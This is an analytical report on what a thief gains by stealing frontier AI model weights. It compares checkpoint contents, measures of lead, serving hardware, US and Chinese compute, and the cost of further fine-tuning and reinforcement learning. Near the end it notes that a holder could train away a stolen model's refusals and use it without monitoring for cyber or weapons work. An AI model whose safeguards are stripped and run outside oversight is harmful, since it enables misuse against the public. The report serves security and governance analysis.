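# How much of an AI developer's lead survives the theft of a frontier model

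## What a stolen checkpoint contains and what counts as a lead

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, the layout of the calculations that use those numbers, they determine what the model can do. Building a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts. Copying one costs very little, because the weights are a file. Some developers let anyone download that file, and their models are called open-weight models. The developers of the most capable systems, called frontier models, mostly keep it secret. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so the developer can keep using and selling its model, but it may lose its lead over whoever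 holds the copy.

How much of the lead goes is a matter of open disagreement. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote on 30 September 2026 to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, asking for data on every known attempt to get at their weights. According to Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story, Khanna warned that Chinese theft of an advanced model's weights could cost the United States its lead in AI with the stroke of a keyboard. Some security researchers go as far. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, a paper on protecting weights in the memory of AI chips, write that a competitor could reuse, adapt or serve a stolen model at negligible cost, "eliminating the original provider's competitive advantage entirely". Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026),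 in *AI Security Priorities*, are a little more careful and speak of potentially years of technological advantage. (Several of them work for a firm that sells security assessments to AI developers, which the paper discloses.)

An earlier version of this claim appears in *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, which called possession of the weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". The reasoning behind it comes from RAND, the American research institute, and is quoted at length in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024). RAND argued that weights are uniquely worth protecting because they are the result of all the costly things that go into a model, including computing power, processed data and algorithmic work. It added that a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost "in some (though not all) cases", a qualification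 that the word "entirely" leaves out.

On the other side, Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that the weights reveal the architecture "but not much else", so a thief gains little research insight from them. Banerjee says the post took seven minutes of dictation and an hour of polishing, and allows two exceptions to its argument. A model might have absorbed the developer's secrets from internal documents in its training data, and an unreleased model might be good enough at AI research to speed up the thief's own work. Banerjee also notes that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the algorithmic secrets too. A thief is therefore unlikely to take only the weights, but that case is the right place to start because it separates what the weights provide from what the thief gets by other means.

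The writers disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Jain and colleagues consider a company for which "the trained model is the entire product" and ask what a rival could do with that product, while Banerjee asks what a rival could learn about making the next one. RAND's premise that weights represent the result of data, computing power and know-how is compatible with both views, because a result doesn't have to contain what went into producing it. Whether a stolen checkpoint does depends on how developers make a model and what they save to disk.

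### How a model comes to exist

Bengio and colleagues divide model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other material. In pre-training, the model processes this material on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, while the training software adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the model's errors. The resulting base model has learned a broad range of patterns and can continue a text plausibly, but it is awkward to use for specific tasks.

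Post-training makes the model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on chosen examples of good work. In reinforcement learning, they let it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed. They judge success by human preferences or by an automatic check, such as whether a proof holds or a program passes its tests. Bengio and colleagues describe post-training as requiring moderate computing power but a lot of labor, although artificially generated data is reducing the labor.

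After post-training, developers turn a model into a product by connecting it to a chat interface, web search, content filters and the software that lets it plan and act over many steps, often called scaffolding. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models of different sizes with an interface and other components. Users get access only after this work is done, and developers then keep correcting and updating what they have deployed, but a stolen copy receives none of those updates.

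### What is in the file, and what is not

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment in its training. It stores the weights as tensors, which are tables of numbers, normally with a name, shape and number format for each. It usually comes with a small configuration file, which records the main design settings, and a small tokenizer, which converts text into the numbered fragments that the model processes.

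A checkpoint is large, but it can fit on a handful of ordinary disks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. These take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, a compressed format that operators use to save memory.

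Most of what the developer used to produce the weights is stored elsewhere. The closest thing to an exception is the optimizer state, a record of how each weight has recently been changing, which the training software needs to resume a run exactly where it stopped. Under a common recipe, the software keeps a high-precision copy of each weight and two running averages, at four bytes each, so a full training snapshot of a model the size of Kimi K3 would take up about 34 terabytes. Developers don't need this record once they deploy a model, and they normally leave it out of the copies that serve customers. A thief without it can still train the model further, with some instability at the start.

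A stolen checkpoint also lacks the training data, which is a larger gap. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that finding or creating datasets that improve a model is a major element of cutting-edge AI research. The data is therefore an asset in its own right, and the weights hold only a compressed residue of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites two 2025 papers on extracting training material from open models, one on memorized pieces of copyrighted books and the other on alignment data, the examples developers use to shape a model's behavior. A thief may therefore recover fragments, but these would fall far short of the full corpus and would not include the developer's filters or the proportions in which it mixed its sources.

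A stolen checkpoint also lacks the reinforcement-learning environments used to train the model. An environment is a practice task with a scoring rule, such as broken software with tests that pass only when someone has repaired it. Developers build large collections of these. The checkpoint contains whatever skill the model acquired there, but a thief who wants to teach that skill to a different model, or improve it further in this one, needs their own environments or has to use the stolen model in some way as a teacher. The checkpoint similarly reflects what the developer learned from failed experiments and the work that went into the training code, including its schedules and fixes for runs that went wrong, but it doesn't include the code or the experiment records.

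The weights also don't include the serving software, system prompts, tools and scaffolding that sit between the model and its user. Serving software splits a very large model across many chips and handles thousands of requests together, which greatly affects what each answer costs. System prompts are standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's own.

A checkpoint is still useful without the training code and data, as lawful use of open-weight models shows. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers of these models release neither the training code nor the datasets, and that Meta's Llama models come only with the code for running them. People all over the world still run and adapt such models. They do have help that a thief would lack, since the developer publishes instructions and wants the model to work for them. Still, the missing code and data limit a holder's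 ability to learn how the model was trained and repeat that training much more than they limit the holder's ability to run it.

Public discussion often blurs the boundary between weights and other assets. The Reuters story on Khanna's letters (read in translation) defines weights as the exact parameters "and the code" that make a model work, which combines two separate assets. Senators were more precise in April 2026, when they asked nine companies by letter how many Chinese nationals had direct or indirect privileged access to "weights or weight-adjacent assets" (Axios, *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, 2026). Anyone judging a particular theft should ask about the adjacent assets separately.

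### What an engineer can work out from the numbers

A thief who has the tensors but no documentation can infer much of the architecture from their shapes. The vocabulary table has one row for each text fragment, so the number of rows is the size of the vocabulary, and the number of columns is the width of the model. The number of times the same group of tensors repeats is the number of layers. If each layer holds dozens of parallel tables of identical shape, the model is almost certainly a mixture of experts, a design in which only a few of the parallel parts work on any given fragment. Jain and colleagues argue that even unlabeled numbers are regular enough for an outsider to infer where the layers begin and what shapes the tensors have.

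Some design choices are not recorded in a checkpoint's tensors, such as how many experts process each token and which mathematical function is applied between two weight matrices. For a conventional model, an engineer can work these out by trial, because there are only a few usual options and a wrong one makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. This is much harder if the developer has invented something that outsiders have never seen, because there is no list of candidates to try. Reasonable estimates of the work then range from a few months for a small team to impractical, and the value of the theft may depend on whether the thief also took the few pages of code that run the model.

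Banerjee seems to be right, though, that the weights don't show how the developer arrived at them. Training on different datasets, in different orders and on different schedules, can produce models of similar ability. Nobody can tell from the final weights which learning rate the developer used in the third week, why it dropped one source of data, or which ten ideas it tried before the one that worked.

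The remaining exception is secrets the model absorbed in training. If a developer trains a model on its own internal documents, a thief could ask the model about them. A reader who replied to Banerjee doubted that frontier models are trained on such documents at all. Outsiders can't check this, but the developer can, and it would be one of the first things worth checking after a theft.

### Which checkpoint the thief took

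A developer has many checkpoints, and "the model" may refer to any of them. A thief can use a post-trained checkpoint immediately. A base model is the product of the training stage that uses the most computing power, but the thief must still do the post-training. That remaining work matters more than it did a few years ago. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in capability have increasingly come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, rather than from making models bigger.

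Whether the developer had already released the model matters just as much. According to Jain and colleagues, weights in training change constantly and stay in a small number of tightly managed clusters, while a deployed checkpoint remains the same across millions of requests and sits in many copies on hardware that often belongs to someone else. If that is right, the copy most exposed to theft is also one that the developer has already started to improve on. An insider, however, might be able to choose between stealing a deployed checkpoint and stealing weights still in training.

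A stolen checkpoint's snapshot age is how far it is behind the victim's best internal model on the day of the theft, measured in months of the victim's own progress. It is close to zero for a new internal model but may be a year or more for the model behind last year's product. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited launch on 7 April, though it is uncertain whether this was the same version. Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview (trained on its outputs), followed in June. A thief who copied Fable 5 on its first day would thus have acquired, at best, roughly what Anthropic's staff could use three and a half months earlier.

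The value of a stolen checkpoint also depends on the model's size. Developers commonly sell a smaller model that costs less to run and keep a larger one for internal use or selected customers, and a product such as ChatGPT uses several models. The smaller model may be almost as capable. scaling01 puts Mythos Preview at 161 and Fable 5 at 160 on a common index of capability, with margins of error that overlap almost completely. A thief who got the smaller model could therefore be better off than one who got the larger, because it would have nearly the same ability and need fewer chips to run. However, the index may not capture everything the larger model can do.

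### Four senses of "lead"

People who argue about whether a theft ends a lead often have different quantities in mind, and at least four are in circulation.

The most common measure of a lead is time. scaling01 describes the gap between two developers as the time one needs to reach the other's capabilities, and distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current position. Reports usually give the backward-looking gap because it is based on past events, although models come out at irregular intervals and the analyst has to choose between comparing neighboring releases and fitting a trend line. The forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on assumptions about the follower's chips, talent and help from AI.

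Let *G* be the difference in capability on some scale. If both sides move at steady speeds, then:

backward-looking gap = *G* ÷ (leader's speed)

forward-looking gap = *G* ÷ (follower's speed)

If a leader at 160 points gains 15 a year and a follower at 150 gains 12, the leader passed 150 eight months ago, but the follower will need ten months to reach 160. These backward-looking and forward-looking gaps are equal only when both developers improve at the same rate. When the follower is slower, the backward-looking gap understates how far behind it is. For Chinese and American models in July 2026, scaling01 estimated a backward-looking gap of about five months and a forward-looking gap of about eleven, the latter counted from the launch of Mythos Preview. It is best to reserve "lead" for the forward-looking gap, since that is the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's current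 level.

The second sense is level, the *G* in those formulas. A widely used scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index of the research institute Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. It assumes that a model's result on a test depends on the model's capability *C*, the test's difficulty *D* and a slope *s* that expresses how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones:

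expected result = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test gets half the marks. Epoch fits all the models and tests together to find the values of *C* that best account for the observed results. Each model's *C* is an average over fields, so it doesn't show when a developer is level with a rival in one field and well ahead in another. For example, scaling01 found Kimi K3 comparable to the American frontier in coding but still behind a seven-month-older American model on a hard mathematics benchmark.

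A lead also depends on how many copies of the model each side can run. A country that can run ten million instances has an advantage over one that can run a hundred thousand of the same model, and stealing a checkpoint doesn't provide the chips needed to close that gap. scaling01 argues that in an open race it matters whether a side has a million of the latest processors or only an older generation, because memory and computing power determine how many instances it can deploy and how fast they work. Banerjee similarly concludes that a state such as Russia could not undercut OpenAI commercially with OpenAI's own stolen model, because it lacks the chips and economies of scale.

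The last of the four is speed of progress, in points per year on an index or some similar unit. It is the hardest to measure. When scaling01 leaves one data point, Mythos Preview, out of Anthropic's trend, the estimated speed falls from 25 points a year to 18. How the other three change in the future also depends on speed.

A single theft affects the thief's level, number of copies and speed very unevenly. It can raise the level in one step. It adds no chips, so the thief can run more copies only if it already has spare hardware. It doesn't directly increase speed unless the stolen model is good at research or the thief also got some know-how.

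In the earlier example, suppose the follower at 150 steals the leader's newest model, puts it to use immediately, and keeps improving at its old rate of 12 points a year. On the first day both are at 160, and the lead is zero by either measure of time. The leader is ahead again within weeks. After a year it is at 175 and the thief is at 172, so the thief needs three months to reach the leader's current level. Without the theft, it would have been at 162 and needed thirteen months, so the theft still saves it ten months a year later. The example may overstate the thief's gains in some respects, since putting a stolen model to use takes time, but it may understate them in others if the model speeds up the thief's research. It also assumes a single theft. A thief with continuing access could take each new checkpoint as it appears, and would in effect advance at the leader's pace.

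### The public record

There are few, if any, public cases of model weight theft to study. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. Alper, reporting on Khanna's letters around the start of October 2026, wrote that few cases are known in which malicious actors have stolen weights. The two statements may differ only because "confirmed" and "publicly documented" are stricter standards than "known".

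More recent reporting describes several breaches but no theft of weights. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that an outsider took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI's internal messages in 2023. It also reports that in July 2026 researchers from a security firm got into some of OpenAI's systems, including the repository that holds most of its code. OpenAI said the repository does not contain its models' weights. In January a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential material on the company's AI technology. In late October a startup said it had reached Anthropic's internal channels, where staff discussed sensitive details of models; Anthropic described the data as business contacts and basic account records. Outsiders have verifiably obtained mostly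 material that a checkpoint does not contain.

A joint House report of 20 November 2026, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), finds that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". In Alper's account of the same dispute, extracting a model means training another model on its outputs. This is distillation, which doesn't require access to the weights. If the report uses "extracted" in the same sense, its finding is not evidence of weight theft.

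The public record is also weak evidence that no theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed, and a victim that discovers it has commercial reasons to say little. A state that holds a stolen model also has reasons to hide it. Banerjee notes that exposure would harm the state diplomatically, and that a developer could probably recognize its own model if the thief offered it to the public, for example through a hidden passphrase to which only that model responds. Governments may know more than they publish, since the House report has a classified annex.

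## Work out how much of the stolen model's capability the thief can use

A thief who has copied a checkpoint needs machines to run it on, and the number of machines depends mainly on two properties of the model. The total number of parameters determines how much fast memory the machines need, because they have to hold all the weights at once. The number of active parameters, those used to produce a given token (a word or piece of a word), determines how much calculation each token takes.

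### The hardware for one copy

Outsiders don't know the size of the leading closed models, so an open-weight model has to stand in for them. A good candidate is Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral published on 29 October 2026. It is weaker than the best American models, but Mistral (2026) gives its exact size as 1.05 trillion parameters, 52 billion of them active. Some accounts give 49 billion active parameters, a count that, according to CodeReport Global's *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (2026), leaves out the embedding and output layers, which translate between text and the model's internal numbers. The model is a mixture of experts, and news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that it uses only four of its 128 experts at each step, plus one that is always active.

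At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.05 TB. Nvidia's H200, a widely used accelerator (a chip built for AI calculations), has 141 GB of memory. A server usually contains eight, with 1,128 GB in total, so the model fits with 78 GB to spare. People already run models this way. The *Mistral-Large-3 Instruct Usage Guide* for vLLM, a free program that runs language models, shows how to start Mistral's previous large model, which has 675 billion parameters, on one such server.

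Compression reduces the number of chips needed to run the model. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that the four-bit version takes up about 610 GB and needs four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips. Two-bit versions from another group take up 302 to 378 GB, small enough for an Apple desktop computer with 512 GB of memory, but nobody has published measurements of how much ability the model loses.

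By the usual estimate, generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. That makes 104 billion operations per token for Mistral Large 4, or 98 billion on the lower count. In theory, eight H200s can perform about 16 quadrillion eight-bit operations a second, enough for 150,000 tokens. A single user would get at most about 700 tokens a second, because the chips have to fetch about 52 GB of active weights from memory for each token, and their combined memory bandwidth is roughly 38 TB a second. More than 99 percent of their calculating capacity would sit idle.

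### What batching changes

Operators avoid this waste by batching, or fetching the weights once and using them for many users' tokens. In a mixture of experts, different tokens need different experts, so a large batch uses nearly all 1.05 TB of weights at every step. The server can then take only about 34 steps a second, but each step produces a token for every user. With 250 users it would produce around 8,500 tokens a second, twelve times what it could produce for one user.

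The spare memory limits the size of the batch. For each conversation, the server stores a record of the text so far, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process everything again for each new token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts this record at about 280 MB for 8,000 tokens on Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. If Mistral Large 4 needs a similar amount, 78 GB is enough for roughly 250 conversations of that length. But an agent (a model working through a long task by itself) might need a record of 128,000 tokens, and 78 GB would hold only 17 of those.

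Newer hardware produces output much faster. Epoch AI modeled Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips, which has 13.4 TB of memory. The rack's total output rose with the number of users, up to about 870 users with 8,000-token requests or 130 with 25,000-token requests. Beyond that point, the chips could not calculate any faster, so extra users only slowed one another down. After adjusting the model to fit 111 real test runs, Epoch AI estimated that a rack could produce about 400,000 output tokens a second for the shorter requests, or about five times as many per chip as in the H200 example. Part of the difference comes from four-bit storage and from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. An owner of H200s could adopt much of this too.

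### A thief with 100,000 accelerators

Suppose the thief has 100,000 accelerators and the victim has a million of the same type. If each copy of the model fills a server of eight accelerators, the thief can load 12,500 copies and the victim 125,000. Each copy serves many users, so tokens or simultaneous tasks are a more useful measure. Epoch AI's estimates imply that, if both sides had GB200 racks, the thief could generate around 550 million output tokens a second on short requests, or 14 million on requests with 128,000 tokens of context. At 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed Epoch AI assumes users will accept, the lower rate would support about 400,000 agents working at once. The victim could run about four million.

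Batching makes both fleets far more productive, but the ratio stays at ten to one as long as both sides have enough work to fill their batches. A thief with only a few tasks gets less out of each machine, because a server costs nearly as much to run when it handles one conversation as when it handles 250. The ratio would also widen if the thief had older chips or less efficient serving software.

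Neither the victim nor the thief can devote all its AI chips to one model. The victim needs chips to train its next model, and the thief's are probably busy too. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing roughly tenfold a year while the world's capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold, although it calls its demand estimates highly uncertain. Most of the chips a thief used for a stolen model would have to come from other work.

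The thief would do better to use an open model for routine work, and could keep the stolen model for tasks that open models fail at. Epoch AI's *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* (2026) estimates that those chips have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents on efficient open models.

A larger stolen model would reduce all these numbers. Even in four-bit form, the larger Kimi K3 wouldn't fit on eight H200s. With a model five times the size of Mistral Large 4, in both total and active parameters, the thief and the victim could each run very roughly a fifth as many agents.

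### Ord's argument that inference lowers the value of stolen weights

Whether 400,000 agents is a lot depends on how much computing power each task needs. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who directs a research center at RAND, treated the cost of running a stolen model as negligible, usually less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. But models that reason at length before answering can use many tokens on a single task.

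The philosopher Toby Ord reached a very different conclusion in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He considered a scenario in which training compute levels off at about the amount OpenAI used for GPT-4, its 2023 model, while developers use a hundred times as much inference compute for each task. Stealing the weights would then save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was already falling about fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay for inference, and this would cost much more than the avoided training if the thief used the model on anything like the scale of the leading products. A given set of chips could also handle only one percent as many tasks at a time.

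Ord gave a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of spending, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training compute + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference compute

By this rule, a hundredfold increase in inference has about the same effect as a 25-fold increase in pre-training. A thief with a tenth of the victim's accelerators can run as many tasks as the victim only by giving each one a tenth of the computing power. Its results would roughly resemble those of a model pre-trained with a fifth as much compute. Ord warned against relying too heavily on such formulas, since extra inference helps most with problems whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics and programming, and much less with other problems.

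### Whether training leveled off

The premise this argument depends on has not held up well. Nevo cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while Bengio and colleagues now put the cost of a leading model in the hundreds of millions. These estimates may not cover the same expenses. But a dollar buys more compute than it did in 2023, so if spending on training has risen, training compute has probably risen by more.

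Ord also considered that developers might spend the extra inference during training. They might have a model work on problems at great length, then train it or its successor on the best results. Much of the benefit would then be in the weights, and a thief would get it without paying for it. Reinforcement learning similarly turns computing power into lasting skill. Lautier reports that Mistral gave Large 4 three more weeks of reinforcement learning after releasing a preview on 6 October, and that its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 28 to 41 percent. These are the company's own figures, but they show how much a few weeks of training can add to a checkpoint.

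Researchers also disagree about how long high inference costs last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to a later post in which Ord argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs. Epoch AI agrees that new and harder tasks are expensive at first, but estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls "very roughly" five to tenfold a year. To get about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed around 43 million output tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that prices for a given benchmark result had fallen remarkably fast.

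Epoch AI gives the example of a task that costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it. At the fastest rate of decline, the same task would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. Epoch AI adds that the trend could slow, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models that have learned from larger ones.

A thief with a single checkpoint gets only some of this saving. It can use better serving software and, if it can obtain them, better chips. But much of the fall in cost comes from new models that are smaller or reason more briefly. To get that part of the saving, the thief would have to train the stolen model further or use it to train a smaller one. Other developers' new models also reach the same capability at ever lower cost, so the stolen one gives less of an advantage over time. Falling costs therefore weaken Ord's point about the thief's bills but strengthen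 the case that the copy will soon be out of date.

High costs per task can also be misleading. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models use more computing power partly because they complete larger tasks, and suggests that most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable spending on inference. In a related post, Redwood Research looks at the longest tasks that frontier models can complete half the time. It estimates that the models do these tasks for roughly 3 percent of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen. At that price, a government or large company could easily afford to use a stolen model, but getting enough chips would be difficult.

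Only the part of Ord's argument about scale holds up. A thief with few accelerators can't use a reasoning model as widely as the victim does unless it does less reasoning per query. But stolen weights are worth much more than the cost of training another GPT-4.

### The same weights can produce different results

The software around a model can matter as much as the number of chips. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation tested it that month on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the program that passes the puzzles to the model and carries out its moves. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long task. The foundation published both results on the same day,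 so the difference doesn't come from a newer model.

A thief who had taken only Astra's weights would probably start nearer the lower score. The thief could try to write a similar harness, and a capable team might succeed fairly quickly, especially if OpenAI had described the features to its customers. So this part of the victim's advantage may be short-lived. The effect may also be larger on ARC-AGI-3 than on most tests, because a model has to remember what it has learned over many moves.

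A shortage of computing power is harder to fix. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that Astra, under a fixed budget, solved two open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and five across all attempts. Someone limited to the fixed budget would have seen it solve only two. When a victim or a government describes what a stolen model can do, it is therefore worth asking which software and budget produced the result, and whether the thief has anything similar.

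### American and Chinese computing power

If the suspected thief is Chinese, estimates of national computing power roughly indicate how many chips might be available, but the estimates are less comparable than they look. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports an analysis by the US Federal Reserve. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, gives more recent ratios in a late 2026 podcast episode. Two 2026 reports from Epoch AI cover chip supply: *Diversion and resale* estimates how many chips smugglers have brought into China, and *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* covers production. Some figures are in H100 equivalents, which express computing power as a number of Nvidia H100 chips.

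| Date | Estimate | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | US about 74%, China 14% | Share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity that each country controls | Federal Reserve, in Just Security |
| Through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents, median 660,000 | Chips smuggled into China; the median is about a third of China's total | Epoch AI |
| Late 2026 | US about 16 times China | AI computing power that each country has | 80,000 Hours |
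| Late 2026 | US about 50 times China | AI computing power that each country makes | 80,000 Hours |
| 2026 | Huawei less than 4% of Nvidia | AI computing power that each company produces in the year | Epoch AI |

The Federal Reserve's shares imply a ratio of about five to one, well below the later estimate of sixteen. The smuggling estimate is closer to the Federal Reserve's. If 660,000 H100 equivalents are a third of China's total, the total is about two million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of more than 15 million in January 2026, which would give China around 13 percent. Growth may explain some of the gap between the two ratios, since a country that added little while world capacity tripled would quickly lose share. But Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI in 2026, according to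 80,000 Hours, so the estimates probably also differ in what they include.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts who owns chips, but notes that most frontier developers don't own the ones they use. Chinese companies rent a lot of capacity abroad. 80,000 Hours says that Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, that ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway, and that most of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. A thief could easily move a stolen model to rented chips abroad, since a terabyte of weights fits on one disk. But this would be riskier than using domestic chips, because it would put the evidence on someone else's machines, perhaps in a country that cooperates with the victim's government.

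Chips also differ in how well they perform in practice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of computing power by rated speed, but cautioned that this might not reflect real performance. Inference also depends on memory, and 80,000 Hours reports that China can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

None of these national figures is a good substitute for the number of chips a particular thief has. Even in the United States, the leading companies use only part of the AI compute that exists, as the title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* indicates. If each of the assumed thief's 100,000 accelerators matched an H100, the thief would have about 5 percent of China's estimated total. One company might have that many, and a government could assemble more by taking chips from several.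 The most useful comparison is between the number of accelerators the thief and the developer can each spare to run the model.

### Uses that need few copies

A tenfold shortage of chips matters a great deal to a thief who wants to serve millions of customers, automate much of an economy or run huge numbers of copies to do AI research, but it matters much less for a cyber operation. Under the earlier assumptions, one server of eight H200s can run 17 agents with 128,000 tokens of context each, so a hundred agents would need six servers, or 48 accelerators, which is 0.05% of the thief's assumed fleet.

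Models of this size can already do some of the relevant work quickly. Gerke's *Large 4* reports Mistral's claim that its model solved 18 of 19 exercises in a timed security contest within 40 minutes. The claim is the company's own, and real targets, unlike practice exercises, have defenders and unfamiliar software. Still, the result suggests that a few copies of a stronger model could be useful to an attacker. Weapons research may need even fewer copies, since a small team asking technical questions would use only part of one server and would often be waiting for laboratory work.

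Nevo's main worry was misuse of this kind. Someone who holds the weights can train away the model's refusals and use it without the developer's monitoring. The danger is the same even if the developer has a better model a few months later. On this view, anyone assessing a theft should ask whether the stolen model is good enough for a particular harmful task. The number of chips the thief has matters only if it is too small for that task.

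Some tasks do need a lot of computing power, because success takes many attempts or very long reasoning. But Ord observed that someone who cares about only a few important tasks can spend an enormous amount of inference on each. A thief with 100,000 accelerators and a hundred tasks could give each task a thousand. The victim could give each ten thousand, but Ord also noted that many methods stop benefiting from more inference at some point. If that happens before a thousand accelerators, the victim's larger fleet gives it no advantage on those tasks.

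## Work out what the thief can build from the stolen model

Running a stolen model gives the thief the abilities of a single checkpoint. To get further, the thief has to do more training. It can fine-tune the stolen model on new examples, continue its reinforcement learning, or use it as a teacher for its own model. AI developers do all of this routinely, so the costs are fairly easy to estimate. Mistral Large 4, with 1.05 trillion parameters and 52 billion of them active, can again stand in for the stolen model.

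### Fine-tuning the stolen model

Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce the answers in the thief's examples. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, three times as many as ordinary use, so a model of this size needs roughly 312 billion operations per token. A large fine-tuning set has a few billion tokens. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for R1, DeepSeek's early-2025 reasoning model. One pass over that much text would take about 1,850 chip-hours on H200s running at 30 percent of their theoretical 16-bit speed. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $5,500.

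Memory is a bigger obstacle. Full fine-tuning requires about 16 bytes for every weight: two for the weight, two for the correction being calculated, and twelve for the optimizer state. The total is almost 17 TB, which would fill about 120 H200s before they processed any text, whereas eight can run the model. A thief with few chips could use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a pair of narrow tables alongside each large table of weights. A table measuring 10,000 by 10,000 holds 100 million numbers, while a pair measuring 10,000 by 16 holds only 320,000.

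Fine-tuning works well for changing how a model uses its existing abilities. A thief could teach it to work with in-house software, or to answer requests it used to refuse. Fine-tuning is a poor way to make a frontier model more capable in general, because the model learns by imitation and someone has to supply answers better than its own. Training on a narrow set of examples can also damage unrelated skills. Developers guard against this by mixing in some of the original training data. A thief doesn't have that data and would have to use public text or the model's own past answers, which are a reasonable but probably incomplete substitute.

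The thief could also continue pre-training, for instance to update the model's knowledge. Training on a trillion new tokens would take about 290,000 chip-hours, or twelve days on 1,000 H200s, and would cost under $1 million. Even if the real cost were several times higher, it would be small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a new frontier model costs. Avoiding damage to the model is harder. Developers usually reduce the size of each adjustment to the model toward the end of training, and a thief who increases it again will disturb what the model has learned. Without the victim's training records, the thief has to find good settings by trial and error.

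The missing optimizer state matters much less. Under common settings, its running averages mostly reflect the last 20 to 1,000 training steps, so the software can soon rebuild them.

### Continuing the reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the examples people have written for it, because the model learns from its own attempts. In one common method, it attempts the same task several times, and the software compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

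advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The software then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

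This is why a strong starting model is so valuable. If the thief's own model solves a task once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight attempts will contain at least one success only about 8 percent of the time. If the stolen model solves the same task once in four attempts, about 90 percent of groups will contain both successes and failures, so the model can learn from them. CNAS describes the same effect more generally, saying that a model that can already solve more problems learns from harder ones, and that each round of training builds on the last.

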